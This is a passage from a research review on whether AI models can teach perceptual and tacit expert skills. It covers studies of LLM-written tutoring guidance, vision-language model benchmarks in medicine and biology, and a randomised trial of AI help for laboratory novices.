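The BeeWatch program relied on people to list the features that matter. A language model might be able to work out such a list from records of experts at work, including features the experts do not mention when asked. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried this with the skill of responding to children's mistakes in mathematics.

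The researchers used written conversations between tutors and pupils in the first five years of school. Each conversation ended with a pupil's mistake and came with two replies, one from a novice tutor and a better one from an expert. The language model GPT-4o read 320 of these and wrote instructions describing how experts respond. For comparison, the researchers used a three-step guide that an earlier team had developed by interviewing four expert tutors about their thinking.

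The researchers then gave people with no experience of teaching mathematics either one of these guides or no guide. Another group got a guide that GPT-4o had written without reading the conversations, and a further group got one that it had written with an instruction to use only three steps. Each of the five groups had between 85 and 99 people after exclusions. Everyone saw three example conversations with expert replies, then wrote replies to five new mistakes. GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 10 for how useful and how caring it was.

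| Guidance | How far novices scored below experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Written by the model without the conversations | 0.48 |
| Written by the model from the conversations, in three steps | 0.46 |
| Based on interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| Written by the model from the conversations, in any form | −0.09 |

Novices with the last kind of guidance scored about as well as the experts and significantly better than those with the guide from the interviews. The model needed to read the experts' replies and to have freedom in how to present what it found. In related tests where models used the guidance to write their own replies, guidance from an older, weaker model was worse than the guide from the interviews.

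The advantage came almost entirely from the scores for caring. The two guides did not differ significantly in how useful they made novices' replies. The model's second instruction was to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60% of replies from novices with this guidance opened with something like "Good try". The guide from the interviews mentioned encouragement only as one of many options. That guide was meant to describe how experts make decisions, so experts might have done better if the researchers had asked them to write a lesson for beginners.

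Another comparison makes it less clear that the model had found anything specific to expert mathematics tutors. When GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, its overall scores with general tutoring tips from two university websites did not differ significantly from its scores with its own guidance. The tips led to less useful replies, but one set led to more caring ones.

Using a language model as the judge is a smaller problem. Eight experienced tutors rated 40 of the replies, and their overall ratings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's (rank correlation 0.71). Agreement was better for caring (0.79) than for usefulness (0.54).

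The experts' habit of starting with encouragement was relational tacit knowledge, in Collins's terms. It was visible in their replies, and a person or machine only had to state it as a rule. The novices could follow the rule at once because they already knew how to write "Good try".

In the tutoring conversations, the pupil's mistake and the expert's reply were both text, so the model had access to the whole case. That would not be true of a perceptual skill. An expert identifying a woodpecker from a photograph may reply only "Hairy", and everything she based that on is in the photograph. A thousand such replies without the photographs would contain no information about the birds' bills.

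A model that could make out the details in the photographs might still use the method. It could compare the pictures that experts had put in each group, propose a difference, and write it down as an instruction. This is roughly what Biederman and Shiffrar did by hand with their pictures of chicks. The networks that highlighted butterfly wings did part of this job, locating the differences but not describing them. The method should work best where experts use a plain cue without mentioning it. It would help little with a rule as hard to apply as the one for the striped discs.

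The result would also need a different test, in which beginners who had read the instruction identified birds in new photographs, where a kind tone would not help. Cho and colleagues showed that a model can describe how experts communicate, but novices with the model's help did not write significantly more useful replies than novices with the experts' own guide.

### Tutors that see the learner's work

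None of these experiments used a general-purpose language model to teach a perceptual skill and then tested the learners without it. Kotalwar, Purkayastha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics*, used such a model as a tutor and tested people without it, but they taught calculus, to find out whether a tutor helps more when it can see what the learner is doing.

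The 117 adults in the trial had all studied calculus. They worked on paper under a phone camera and could ask the model GPT-5.6 Sol for help in a chat window on a laptop. For 40 of them, the model received only the chat. For 37, it also received an image of the page whenever they asked for help. For the other 40, it analysed the page at regular intervals as well and could step in unasked, for example to point out a serious error.

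When the tutor could see the page through a camera, it spent more of its messages checking the work in progress. When it could also step in, it pointed out more errors and gave more direct hints. Learners in both camera groups rated the help more useful because they did not have to type out their written steps. Three members of the research team checked a sample of the tutor's messages and judged about 97% of the mathematical ones correct.

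Everyone took a 12-minute test without AI before the lesson and another afterwards, with different questions on the same ideas. The average score across all groups rose from 3.3 to 4.6 out of nine. The researchers detected no difference between the groups. After adjustment for scores on the first test, the largest gap was between the two camera groups, where the group whose tutor could step in scored two thirds of a point higher.

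The trial could have missed a real benefit, because it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was about 1.3 points or more, which is as large as the average improvement over the entire lesson. It also had no group without a tutor, so the improvement may have come partly from practice and from the worked solutions that everyone could read. People who began with low scores seemed to gain more from the tutor that could step in, but Kotalwar and colleagues treat this as an idea to test in a larger trial.

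The result provides little evidence about whether a camera would help someone learn a perceptual skill, because the camera mostly recorded writing that the learner could have typed into the chat with some effort. A beginner puzzled by a skin lesion cannot type what she has failed to notice, so a tutor that cannot see the lesion would be missing the details she needs to learn to notice.

Reading medical images is a closer test of perception. *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education* (2026) reports a pilot study in which trainees and junior radiologists learned to find cleft lips and palates in images of unborn babies. One group trained with an AI system that detects clefts, and the other trained in the traditional way. Both groups took an exam after each of four rounds of training.

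On a fixed set of 200 cases, the trainees who used the AI system found 68% to 72% of the clefts, depending on the round, compared with 55% to 63% for the traditional group. The junior radiologists found 86% to 90% with AI training and 77% to 83% without it, and the difference was statistically significant in the third exam. The AI groups did not raise more false alarms, so unlike some trainees in breast examination, they had not simply become more willing to report a finding.

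Every exam used the same 200 cases, so these doctors might do less well with new patients. The scores measure learning only if the doctors took the exams without the system. The system detects clefts, so the study does not show what a text-trained tutor could add by explaining them.

Some teaching material has so far been tested only with machines. *UQMIA* (2026) presents a tutorial on measuring how uncertain AI systems are about medical images, and uses language models to assess how well the tutorial covers the subject. According to the paper, this assessment cannot answer the central question of whether the tutorial improves human learning. It proposes testing medical students, radiologists and researchers before and after the course.

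## What models know of appearance from text and what they make out in images

A tutor can only point out differences that it has learned about or can detect. The bumblebee program took its differences from a table that people had compiled, and the networks that highlighted butterfly wings found theirs in labelled photographs. A text-trained model starts with the large amount that people have written about how things look, sound and feel.

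### Appearance in words

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2024), Raja Marjieh, Ilia Sucholutsky and colleagues had several of OpenAI's GPT models rate the similarity of pairs of colours, pitches, levels of loudness, consonants, tastes and instrument sounds. The models received only text, so a colour, for example, was written as the six-character code that web designers use for it.

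The models' ratings correlated with people's in all six cases. When the researchers turned the ratings into a map, the colours formed a colour wheel, with violet next to red although they are at opposite ends of the spectrum. The pitches formed a spiral, with notes an octave apart close together. GPT-4, which had also learned from images, agreed with people about equally well whether it received the colour itself or only its code.

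So text contains the overall layout of some kinds of sensation. But colour and pitch are favourable cases, because people have written about colour wheels and octaves for centuries, and a model can compare two frequencies by arithmetic. The experiment can't show whether a model pieced the colour wheel together from scattered remarks or learned it from direct descriptions.

Text-trained models did less well in a broader comparison. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, Qihui Xu, Yingying Peng and colleagues (2025) compared model and human ratings of about 4,400 words. Some scales measured emotion or how abstract a word is. Others measured how strongly people experience what the word names through each sense, or which part of the body they use to act on it. Models agreed with people most on the scales that involve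 neither sensation nor movement, less on the senses, and least on actions. Models also trained on images came closer to people on the visual scales. The poor match on actions fits the experiments on touch and handling.

People blind from birth also have to learn what things look like without seeing them. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny (2019) asked 20 such people and two sighted groups to order animals by size and height, and to sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. Blind and sighted people agreed substantially on everything except colour.

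Blind people did not do best on colour, although sighted people found it the easiest feature to put into words. This suggests that blind people had not learned mainly by remembering descriptions, such as "elephants are grey". Kim and colleagues concluded that they mostly work out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives, and blind people's mistakes fitted this explanation. Molly Lewis, Martin Zettersten and Gary Lupyan replied in the same year that patterns in word use could supply much of the same knowledge without deliberate reasoning about kinds, which is closer to how a text-trained model learns.

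Either route works much better for telling an elephant from a bat than for telling apart two species that look alike. A person or model that knows only that the Downy and the Hairy are both black and white woodpeckers of North American woods will infer the same appearance for both. Inferring appearance from an animal's kind gives the features that close relatives share, but a birdwatcher needs to know how they differ. Text can teach that difference only if someone has noticed it and written it down, as many people have for woodpeckers and hardly anyone had for the sex of day-old chicks.

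### Knowing about a bill and finding it

A model can learn from text that a Hairy Woodpecker's bill is about as long as its head. To apply this to a photograph, it has to find the bill and the head among feathers and branches, compare their lengths, and allow for the angle, because a bill that points towards the camera looks short. The text about the bill doesn't explain how to do any of this. Much like a blind person who knows the same fact, a text-only model could correct someone who mixed up the descriptions of Hairy and Downy Woodpeckers, but it couldn't identify the bird at a feeder by sight.

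A model that accepts images may still fail to connect them to what it has read. *Finer* (2024), by Jeonghwan Kim and Heng Ji, tested models including GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that accepted images. The models could list the distinguishing features of a species or breed when given its name, but often failed to do so when given a photograph of it. Today's models are much stronger, so the size of the gap in 2024 is out of date. But the comparison is still a good way to test whether a model that describes a bird correctly is describing the bird in the picture.

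### A map of rocks

Newer models pick up much of what people see. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) studied photographs of rocks, which vary in many ways at once and which geology students have to learn to classify. They used 12 photographs of each of 30 types of rock. They showed several multimodal models all 64,620 possible pairs and had them rate how similar the two rocks looked on a scale from 1 to 9, replying with only a number.

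Sanders and colleagues used a standard technique, multidimensional scaling, to turn each model's ratings into a map that placed rocks closer together the more similar the model had rated them. Each map had eight dimensions, to match one that earlier researchers had made from people's ratings of the same photographs. Sanders's team then rotated and stretched each model's map to fit the human one as closely as possible, and calculated the correlation between the rocks' positions on the two maps along each dimension. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match.

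| What the dimension mainly reflects | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Light or dark | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Size of grain | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Rough or smooth | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Shininess | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Organisation of the texture | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Strength of colour | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Red or green | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Possibly shape | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Stretching one map to fit another can create some agreement where there was little, but it did not guarantee agreement here. A vision network that had only learned to name objects scored 0.01 on red and green after the same stretching. GPT-4o's weak result on that dimension was partly due to limiting the map to eight dimensions. With ten, its correlation for red and green rose to 0.80.

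The researchers also tested whether the maps could predict how people sort rocks. In an earlier experiment, people had learned to put 120 rocks into ten categories. Sanders and colleagues used a theory on which a person classifies a new rock by comparing it with all the examples she remembers. The similarity of two rocks falls off with the distance *d* between them on the map, as

similarity = e^(−*c* × *d*),

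where *c* sets how steeply it falls. In the simplest version, the chance that she picks a category is the total similarity of the new rock to that category's examples, divided by its total similarity to all the examples. Take *c* as 1, and suppose she remembers two pieces of obsidian at a distance of 1 from the new rock and two pieces of basalt at a distance of 2. Each piece of obsidian contributes 0.37 and each piece of basalt 0.14, so she should answer "obsidian" about 73% of the time.

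The theory predicted people's answers, including their mistakes, better with the maps from GPT-4o and Llama 4 than with the map made from people's own ratings. Most pairs had only one or two human ratings, so the human map contained a lot of noise that a model rating every pair in the same way would avoid. The result therefore doesn't show that the models are a better source on what people see than people are.

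A program that can predict which rocks a student will confuse could choose good examples for that student. A model whose map resembles the human one might avoid the mismatch that spoiled Mac Aodha and colleagues' lesson on Chinese characters, but Sanders and colleagues did not try to teach anyone or need the models to explain their ratings. Like many human experts, GPT-4o can place a shiny rock close to other shiny rocks without being able to tell a student what to look for.

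### Scores on expert images

Tests that use specialists' images require more of a model, and some include human scores. The best known in biology is the *Virology Capabilities Test*, which Jasper Götting, Pedro Medeiros and colleagues published in 2025. It has 322 questions about practical virology lab problems, many of them with an image. Each question lists several statements, and the person or model gets credit only for selecting all the correct ones and no others. The experts who supplied the baseline answered questions in their own specialties and could use the internet.

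SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a score of about 61% for OpenAI's newest flagship model, compared with 21.6% for the experts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored about as well as the OpenAI model. These scores exclude questions that a model refused to answer, so they measure a model's knowledge rather than what the public can get from it.

Counting a question as correct only when every statement is judged correctly makes the gap look larger than counting each statement separately would. If a question had five statements and mistakes were independent, someone who judged 74% of statements correctly would get about 22% of questions right, and someone who judged 91% correctly would get about 62%. The gap per statement is still large, and it favours the model.

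SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risks, calls this its flagship benchmark of tacit knowledge. That description fits only some of the kinds of tacit knowledge Collins distinguishes. If an expert can write a question with a correct answer about something laboratories usually leave unsaid, that knowledge is relational, because it can be put into words. A written question cannot test whether somebody has steady hands. The images could test something closer to perceptual skill, but only in questions whose answers depend on them.

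OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces BioBasicsBench, a test that relies more on looking. Its 100 routine tasks are based on raw results from real experiments. OpenAI points out that images in scientific papers are a poor substitute, because scientists choose them for publication, while everyday work is full of failed experiments and ambiguous pictures. Liu, Ho and colleagues make a similar complaint in *LifeSciBench* about biology tests in general, most of which ask narrow knowledge questions.

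DeepTech, a Chinese technology outlet, covered the results in *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026). It reports that the tasks include photographs of gels and of plates with bacterial colonies, microscope images, and instrument readings. GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available marks, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol earned 43.8%. DeepTech gives no score for human scientists, so it's unclear whether a competent technician would score higher or lower than 66.7%.

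When GPT-6 Astra had to count colonies, it missed some that were plainly visible, counted some blank spots as colonies, and reported a total about 12% above the reference count. The total was more accurate than the individual identifications because the missed colonies partly offset the false ones. A student who got only the total would not know that the model had marked colonies where there were none.

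Qualified radiologists were still ahead of AI models in the latest published comparison on one demanding test. *Radiology's Last Exam* (Datta et al., 2025) used 50 difficult cases in which the reader has to name the diagnosis from the images. Radiologists got 83% right and trainees 45%, while GPT-5, the best model at the time, got 30%. Two months later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 51%. Models are improving so fast that these scores cannot show how the models of late 2026 compare with radiologists. The sample is also small, so Gemini 3 Pro's six-point lead over the trainees amounts to only three cases.

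| Test | Score for people | Score for a leading model |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 21.6% (experts) | about 61% (GPT-6.2 Astra, 2026) |
| BioBasicsBench | none given | 66.7% (GPT-6 Astra, 2026) |
| Radiology's Last Exam | 83% (radiologists), 45% (trainees) | 51% (Gemini 3 Pro, 2025) |

Models score higher than experts in virology but lower in radiology. One likely reason is that the virology questions contain a lot of text, which models handle best, while the radiology cases depend almost entirely on the image. The table doesn't prove this explanation, because the scoring and the choice of experts also differ.

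Research on species and breeds mostly uses large collections of labelled photographs made to test vision networks. Jindal, Pal and Chowdhury (2026), in *Instruction Distillation*, used several, including 37 breeds of cat and dog, 102 kinds of flower and 100 types of aircraft. They tested two small models, which identified pets far more reliably than aircraft. In one comparison, with one written hint about a similar picture, accuracy was 72% for pets and 30% for aircraft. They did not test people, and the largest commercial models would probably do better.

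### Checking whether the model looked

A model can score well on questions with pictures without using the pictures. The simplest way to check is to remove them, as Lin Chen, Jinsong Li and colleagues did in *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024). On a popular set of university-level questions, Google's Gemini Pro got 42.9% right without the images, well above chance. It could have inferred some answers from the wording alone, or the questions could have been in its training data.

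The virology test has a similar history. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* reports that OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, scored twice as high as virologists on the test's questions without images. SecureBio has since made a version of the full test that is harder to answer by shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions, so its score evidently doesn't depend on the shortcuts that the new one removed. Running the test without the images would help show how much the score depends on them.

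If a model does well on a question without the picture, the question is a poor test of seeing. The model may still have made a reasonable inference from the text, just as a doctor can guess many diagnoses from a patient's age and symptoms. Testing without the picture can also miss problems, because a model may use the picture in the wrong way, for example by reading a label in the corner of an X-ray.

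Asking the same question about different pictures is a stricter check. NaturalBench, a test from 2024, pairs each question with two photographs that need different answers. If the question is whether the bird's bill is as long as its head, one photograph might show a Hairy Woodpecker and the other a Downy Woodpecker. A model that ignores the photographs gives the same answer both times, so it gets half of the individual answers right, which looks like partial success, but never gets both answers in a pair right.

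Researchers can also alter a picture of a familiar subject so that it no longer matches what the model has read. An Vo, Khai-Nguyen Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, gave animals an extra leg and added a stripe to a well-known sports logo. Models were right only 17% of the time on average when counting features such as these, and they tended to give the number that is normally true. This fault is worrying for anyone learning to tell similar things apart, because learners most need a teacher to examine the specimen itself when it is unusual.

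The remaining check is to ask the model what it saw. *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), by Yu Gu, Jingjing Fu and colleagues, applied this check and the others to medical questions. Leading models, including GPT-5, often answered correctly without the images, changed their answers after trivial changes to the question, and produced convincing but faulty reasoning. A model's account of what it saw therefore doesn't prove that it used the image, and somebody has to compare the two.

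### Seeing the evidence and answering against it

A model may describe a picture accurately but make little use of that description when it answers a question. In *Seeing Is Not Enough*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five models questions about everyday photographs, such as "What color is the car?" when there were several cars of different colours. The right response was to list the colours or ask which car the user meant. By default, the models named a single colour in 95.8% to 100% of cases.

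The researchers then told the models to list every candidate before answering. The share of correct responses rose, but ranged from 15% for one model to 89% for another. Many responses listed several cars correctly and then gave one colour anyway. Marking the candidates on the photograph hardly helped four of the five models. A fixed procedure did help. It required the model to inspect the candidates and judge whether only one fitted the question before deciding. With this procedure and the marks, the share of responses that wrongly settled on one answer fell to between 8.5% and 12% on the main set of photographs. The models still answered normally when there was only one car.

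Some of the original failure may come from conversational convention. A person who hears "What color is the car?" may assume that the questioner means the most prominent one. But the models that listed three cars and then answered as if there were one had already identified all three, so better visual perception would not have corrected the answer.

Dai and colleagues also tested whether models could tell which stage an activity had reached, such as whether a tool had already touched an object. For pictures in which something was changing its physical state, accuracy was 86.1% when the instructions focused on the distinction that mattered in each picture, and 29.4% when they did not. The higher figure is an upper limit, because the researchers had to take the distinction from the correct labels, which also narrowed down the possible answers. General advice to look carefully did not reliably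 beat ordinary step-by-step prompting, much as general courses did little for people comparing faces.

The same fault appears in laboratory work. In one BioBasicsBench task that DeepTech describes, GPT-6 Astra correctly distinguished two patterns of bands in a gel but matched them to the wrong samples, and so chose the wrong colony. DeepTech also reports on *AI Scientists' Last Exam*, a test in which seven models directed equipment in two automated laboratories. During some runs, the equipment developed a hidden error. Claude repeated an earlier measurement, saw that the result had changed and concluded that something was wrong with the system. But it kept mixing results from before and after the change in its calculations, and recovered only in the last round. Kimi noticed the same kind of discrepancy but attributed it to noise.

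Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, found a similar pattern in 20 decisions from real laboratory records. Each model received the records up to the point where the scientists had to choose their next experiment. The models interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely made the right choice, and the best met 40.8% of the grading criteria. A one-sentence hint was enough to show that they had the necessary knowledge. The criteria came from the laboratory's actual decisions, so a different but sensible choice may have lost marks. The laboratory company that built the test also ran each model only once per task.

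In an AI tutor, this failure is easier to fix than poor vision, because a teacher or software developer can require the model to follow a procedure, such as describing the bill before naming the bird. The procedure doesn't help if the model can't make out the bill, because its description will also be wrong.

### Right answers and useful cues

A model that identifies what an image shows can still give the wrong reason. Qiao Jin, Fangyuan Chen and colleagues (2024) had doctors read the explanations that GPT-4V gave for its answers to picture quizzes from a medical journal (*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*). The model chose the right answer 81.6% of the time, slightly more often than doctors did (77.8%). But in 35.5% of the cases it got right, its explanation contained a mistake, most often in describing the image.

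Someone who only wants the diagnosis can accept a flawed explanation, but a student who learns from it will look for the same false cue in the next patient. She may get worse without noticing, like the people whom Towler and colleagues taught to rely on the wrong parts of a face. GPT-4V is now an old model, and its successors surely make fewer such mistakes. The scores on the virology and radiology tests can't show how many fewer, because they measure only whether the answers are right.

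An explanation can be true but useless. "The bill looks longer" is correct for a Hairy Woodpecker, but a beginner does not know how long a bill must be to count as long. Comparing the bill with the head makes the cue usable. Models also give advice that is wrong. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that this happened frequently in a 2025 laboratory trial with novices.

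Jindal and colleagues came closest to testing whether a model's cues are useful. For each labelled training photograph, a model wrote a short instruction describing what the breed, flower or aircraft generally looks like, how it differs from similar ones, and which one people might mistake it for, with a visible feature to check. The same model then had to identify the subjects of new photographs, using either similar training photographs with their labels or only the instructions written for those training photographs.

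One instruction worked at least as well as one photograph on all seven collections, and better on five. The researchers suggest that a single photograph may show an unusual example, while the instruction describes what usually matters. Combining photographs and instructions worked best overall. For pets, ten instructions about individual photographs brought accuracy to 85%, compared with 66% for a single description of each breed, perhaps because animals of one breed vary too much for one paragraph to describe.

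So a model can put into words some cues that help a reader classify pictures it has not seen before. But a separate program had already found the training photographs most similar to the new one, and the instructions included the names of what those photographs showed, so much of the recognition was done before the model read the instructions.

The reader was also a model, already trained on an enormous number of images and able to find an ear or an engine in a photograph. Words that direct such a reader to the right place may not help a beginner, such as a medical student looking at his first chest X-ray. The model also had the instructions available for every picture, so its accuracy corresponds to that of a person who can consult a guide while looking.

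## Randomised trials of AI help for laboratory novices

A novice at a laboratory bench can tell a model what she sees, send it a photograph, follow its advice and ask again if the advice fails. Uplift trials test how well this works by measuring what novices achieve with a model. Testing the model on its own is not enough, because the outcome also depends on what the novice asks and what she can do with the answer.

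### How an uplift trial works

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call such experiments human uplift studies. In a randomised controlled trial (RCT), chance decides who gets the model. If participants chose for themselves, those who picked the model might be keener or better with computers, and researchers could not tell whether the model or those traits had caused any difference in results. Random assignment can still produce unequal groups, but only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

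The comparison group has the internet so that the model gets no credit for what search engines, textbooks and videos already explain.

Assessors should not know which group each result came from. A scientist who expects AI to help might otherwise pass a borderline sample from the AI group. Participants will know whether they have a chatbot, so hope or disappointment may still affect how hard they work.

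A trial also needs enough statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Power depends on how many people take part and how often they succeed. Suppose each group has 75 people and AI doubles the success rate. If the rate rises from 20% to 40%, the groups will have about 15 and 30 successes, a gap that chance rarely produces. If it rises from 4% to 8%, they will have about three and six, which could easily be due to chance.

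### Eight weeks at the bench

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran a randomised trial of AI help in a Massachusetts laboratory from June to August 2025. None of the 153 participants had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, so many knew some biology but had little practical experience of it. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions each.

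Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to work out the method and which of the supplied materials they needed. They could try as often as they liked. Staff taught them safety but nothing else about the work. The 76 people in the internet group could watch videos and read forums but could not post questions or message anyone. The other 77 had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI models before being randomly assigned to a group.

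Participants labelled their samples with secret codes. Two coordinators who knew which group each participant was in collected the samples and mixed those of the two groups before other staff measured them. The criteria for success were numerical, which left little room for opinion.

The main question was how many people would complete three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. Participants also measured small volumes of liquid as a warm-up and RNA in a later task. The table combines the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* with the success rates the researchers assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

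| Task | Internet only: assumed | Internet only: actual | With AI: assumed | With AI: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | – | 78% | – | 82% |
| Cell culture | 53% | 55.3% | 58% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | – | 7% | – | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI greatly reducing success, greatly increasing it or having no effect. A co-author of the trial wrote for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the lack of a significant effect surprised most experts and forecasters.

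The trial had little power to detect an effect on the core tasks because so few people completed them. The researchers had aimed for a 90% chance of detecting the effect they assumed. They calculated afterwards that, with a success rate of 6.6% in the internet group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 12%. If the odds had tripled, raising the rate to about 17%, they would still have missed the effect roughly a quarter of the time.

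Cell culture gives the best evidence that the models helped. Of the 77 people with AI, 53 succeeded, compared with 42 of the 76 without it, a risk ratio of 1.25. The P value was 0.059, so if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about 6% of the time. This narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold, and a test that also counted gaps against AI would give a higher P value.

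Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions or otherwise met the attendance rule, 79.7% succeeded at cell culture with AI and 62.5% without it (P = 0.025). Leaving out people who gave up can bias a trial if AI affects who gives up, but that risk seems small here because the rule excluded 13 people from one group and 12 from the other. However, the researchers compared the groups on several tasks without correcting for the number of comparisons, so one significant result is only moderate evidence. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts.

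After the trial, the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model that used the results of each task to help estimate the effect of AI on the others. The model estimated that novices with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task as those with the internet alone (risk ratio; 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). If 20% of novices could do such a task with the internet alone, the best estimate would be 28% with AI, with an interval from 15% to 52%. For the core tasks together, the pooled risk ratio was 1.32, even though one fewer person had completed them with AI, because the estimate also drew on the AI group's better results on other tasks.

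The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each. The AI group did better on every step except the last one in cloning. Since nobody reaches a late step without passing the early ones, these counts are not independent evidence. But they do suggest that the models helped people get started and get further, even when they didn't finish.

### Cell culture and the trained eye

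Of the five tasks, cell culture is the most relevant to perceptual skill, because it involves judging cells by eye. The researchers write that novices without AI did much better at it than anticipated, and that this challenges the belief that the task is hard for people without a mentor. But the novices' success rate of 55.3% was only slightly above the 53% the researchers had assumed when planning the study. Judging by the same assumptions, the researchers were surprised by how badly people did at cloning and virus production.

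Forty-two people with almost no experience grew human cells successfully without a mentor or an AI model. They had videos, written guides and as many attempts as time allowed, and they got some feedback when a culture died. This fits the theory that learners mainly need cases and feedback, although nobody tested how much the participants learned from either.

The trial did not test visual judgement separately. Staff measured how many cells a participant had grown and how many were alive. A participant could have met the standard by learning to see when her cells were doing badly, by sending the model a photograph and letting it judge, or by following a good routine without judging much by eye. The researchers' reading of the conversations suggests that routine played a large part, because participants got step-by-step instructions for cell culture from the models.

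Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, and the number of uploads did not predict success at cell culture (odds ratio 0.95, where 1 means no relationship; interval 0.59 to 1.52). If the models had helped mainly by analysing images, people who uploaded more might have done better. The interval does not rule out a moderate benefit or harm.

The comparison also wasn't randomised. Participants decided for themselves when to send a picture, and those whose cells were dying had more reason to send one. If pictures helped these participants, their existing difficulties could have masked the benefit in the figures. The co-author writing for METR thinks more data is needed to know whether images help. A trial could settle the question by allowing only a randomly chosen half of the AI group to upload them.

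Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. The researchers suggest that a demonstration may convey skills such as assessing cells by eye better than written conversation does. This is plausible, since a video can show the cells themselves. However, participants rated YouTube above each AI model separately, and the AI group had many models to choose from, so the ratings do not show that this group valued YouTube more than all the models together. The AI group used AI models more often than any single internet resource.

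Such ratings are also weak evidence about learning, as the training in comparing faces showed. Because both groups in the laboratory could use YouTube, the trial cannot show how much the videos helped. If the videos already taught most of what a novice needs to see, a model could have added little.

Over the eight weeks, people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while those who had AI became less convinced that it did. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so fatigue alone probably does not explain the AI users' growing doubts.

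The researchers also looked for kinds of people who benefited more than others, and found none. People who had done better on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at cell culture, with similar odds ratios in the internet group (1.95) and the AI group (1.84). There was therefore no sign that the models made up for weak nonverbal reasoning, though the groups were too small to rule it out.

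### Wrong choices before the hands-on work

Some people took the low success rates as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge that a model cannot supply. Others thought the models of mid-2025 were just not good enough. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, published an analysis of participants' conversations and notebooks. It supports the second explanation for at least part of the cloning task.

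Before doing any cloning by hand, participants had to choose which of the supplied pieces of DNA to combine and which method to use. Both choices require reading and computation but not a trained eye or a steady hand. According to the original records, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials requested the right ones. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, so most of the failures seem to have happened during the hands-on work.

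Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 people had requested several pieces, only some of which were right, so they checked the notebooks to see what each person had used in the last attempt.

| Stage of the cloning task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Requested the right materials, possibly among others | 56 |
| Used the right materials in the last attempt | 33 |
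| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had ended with a plan that could not have worked, regardless of their manual skill, and 17 had a workable plan. The 12 successes amount to a success rate of 21% if 56 people had a workable plan, or 41% if only 29 did.

The arithmetic is correct, but removing anyone who used the wrong materials was certain to raise the success rate, because it reduces the 56 and leaves the 12 successes unchanged. The notebooks show the size of the correction, which is large.

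Classifying people by their last attempt may also count some failures of skill as failures of planning. A participant might have started with the right materials, spoiled the work through poor technique, concluded that the plan was wrong and switched to a worse one. The recoding would then class her as having an unworkable plan, even though her first plan was sound. Recoding every attempt in order would show how often this happened.

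Participants may also have chosen wrongly because they left out information the model needed or ignored a good answer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice, and the original researchers reported the same about cloning. Bad advice therefore surely explains some of the 31 unworkable plans, but the notebook counts alone do not show how many.

These figures cover only the AI group, so they help to explain why so few people with AI succeeded, but not why AI made no difference. Explaining that would require recoding the internet group's notebooks in the same way. About 14 people in the internet group succeeded at cloning. If 25 people in the group had ended with a workable plan, their success rate at the bench would be 56%, higher than the AI group's 41%. If 45 had, the rate would be lower, at 31%. The models would have improved people's plans but not their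 bench work in the first case, and their bench work but not their plans in the second.

The original trial found that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but it used the loose measure that turned out to be misleading. Even with both sets of notebooks, a comparison of people with workable plans would not be fully randomised, because only access to AI was assigned at random. People who arrived at a good plan without AI might be more capable on average than those who did so with it.

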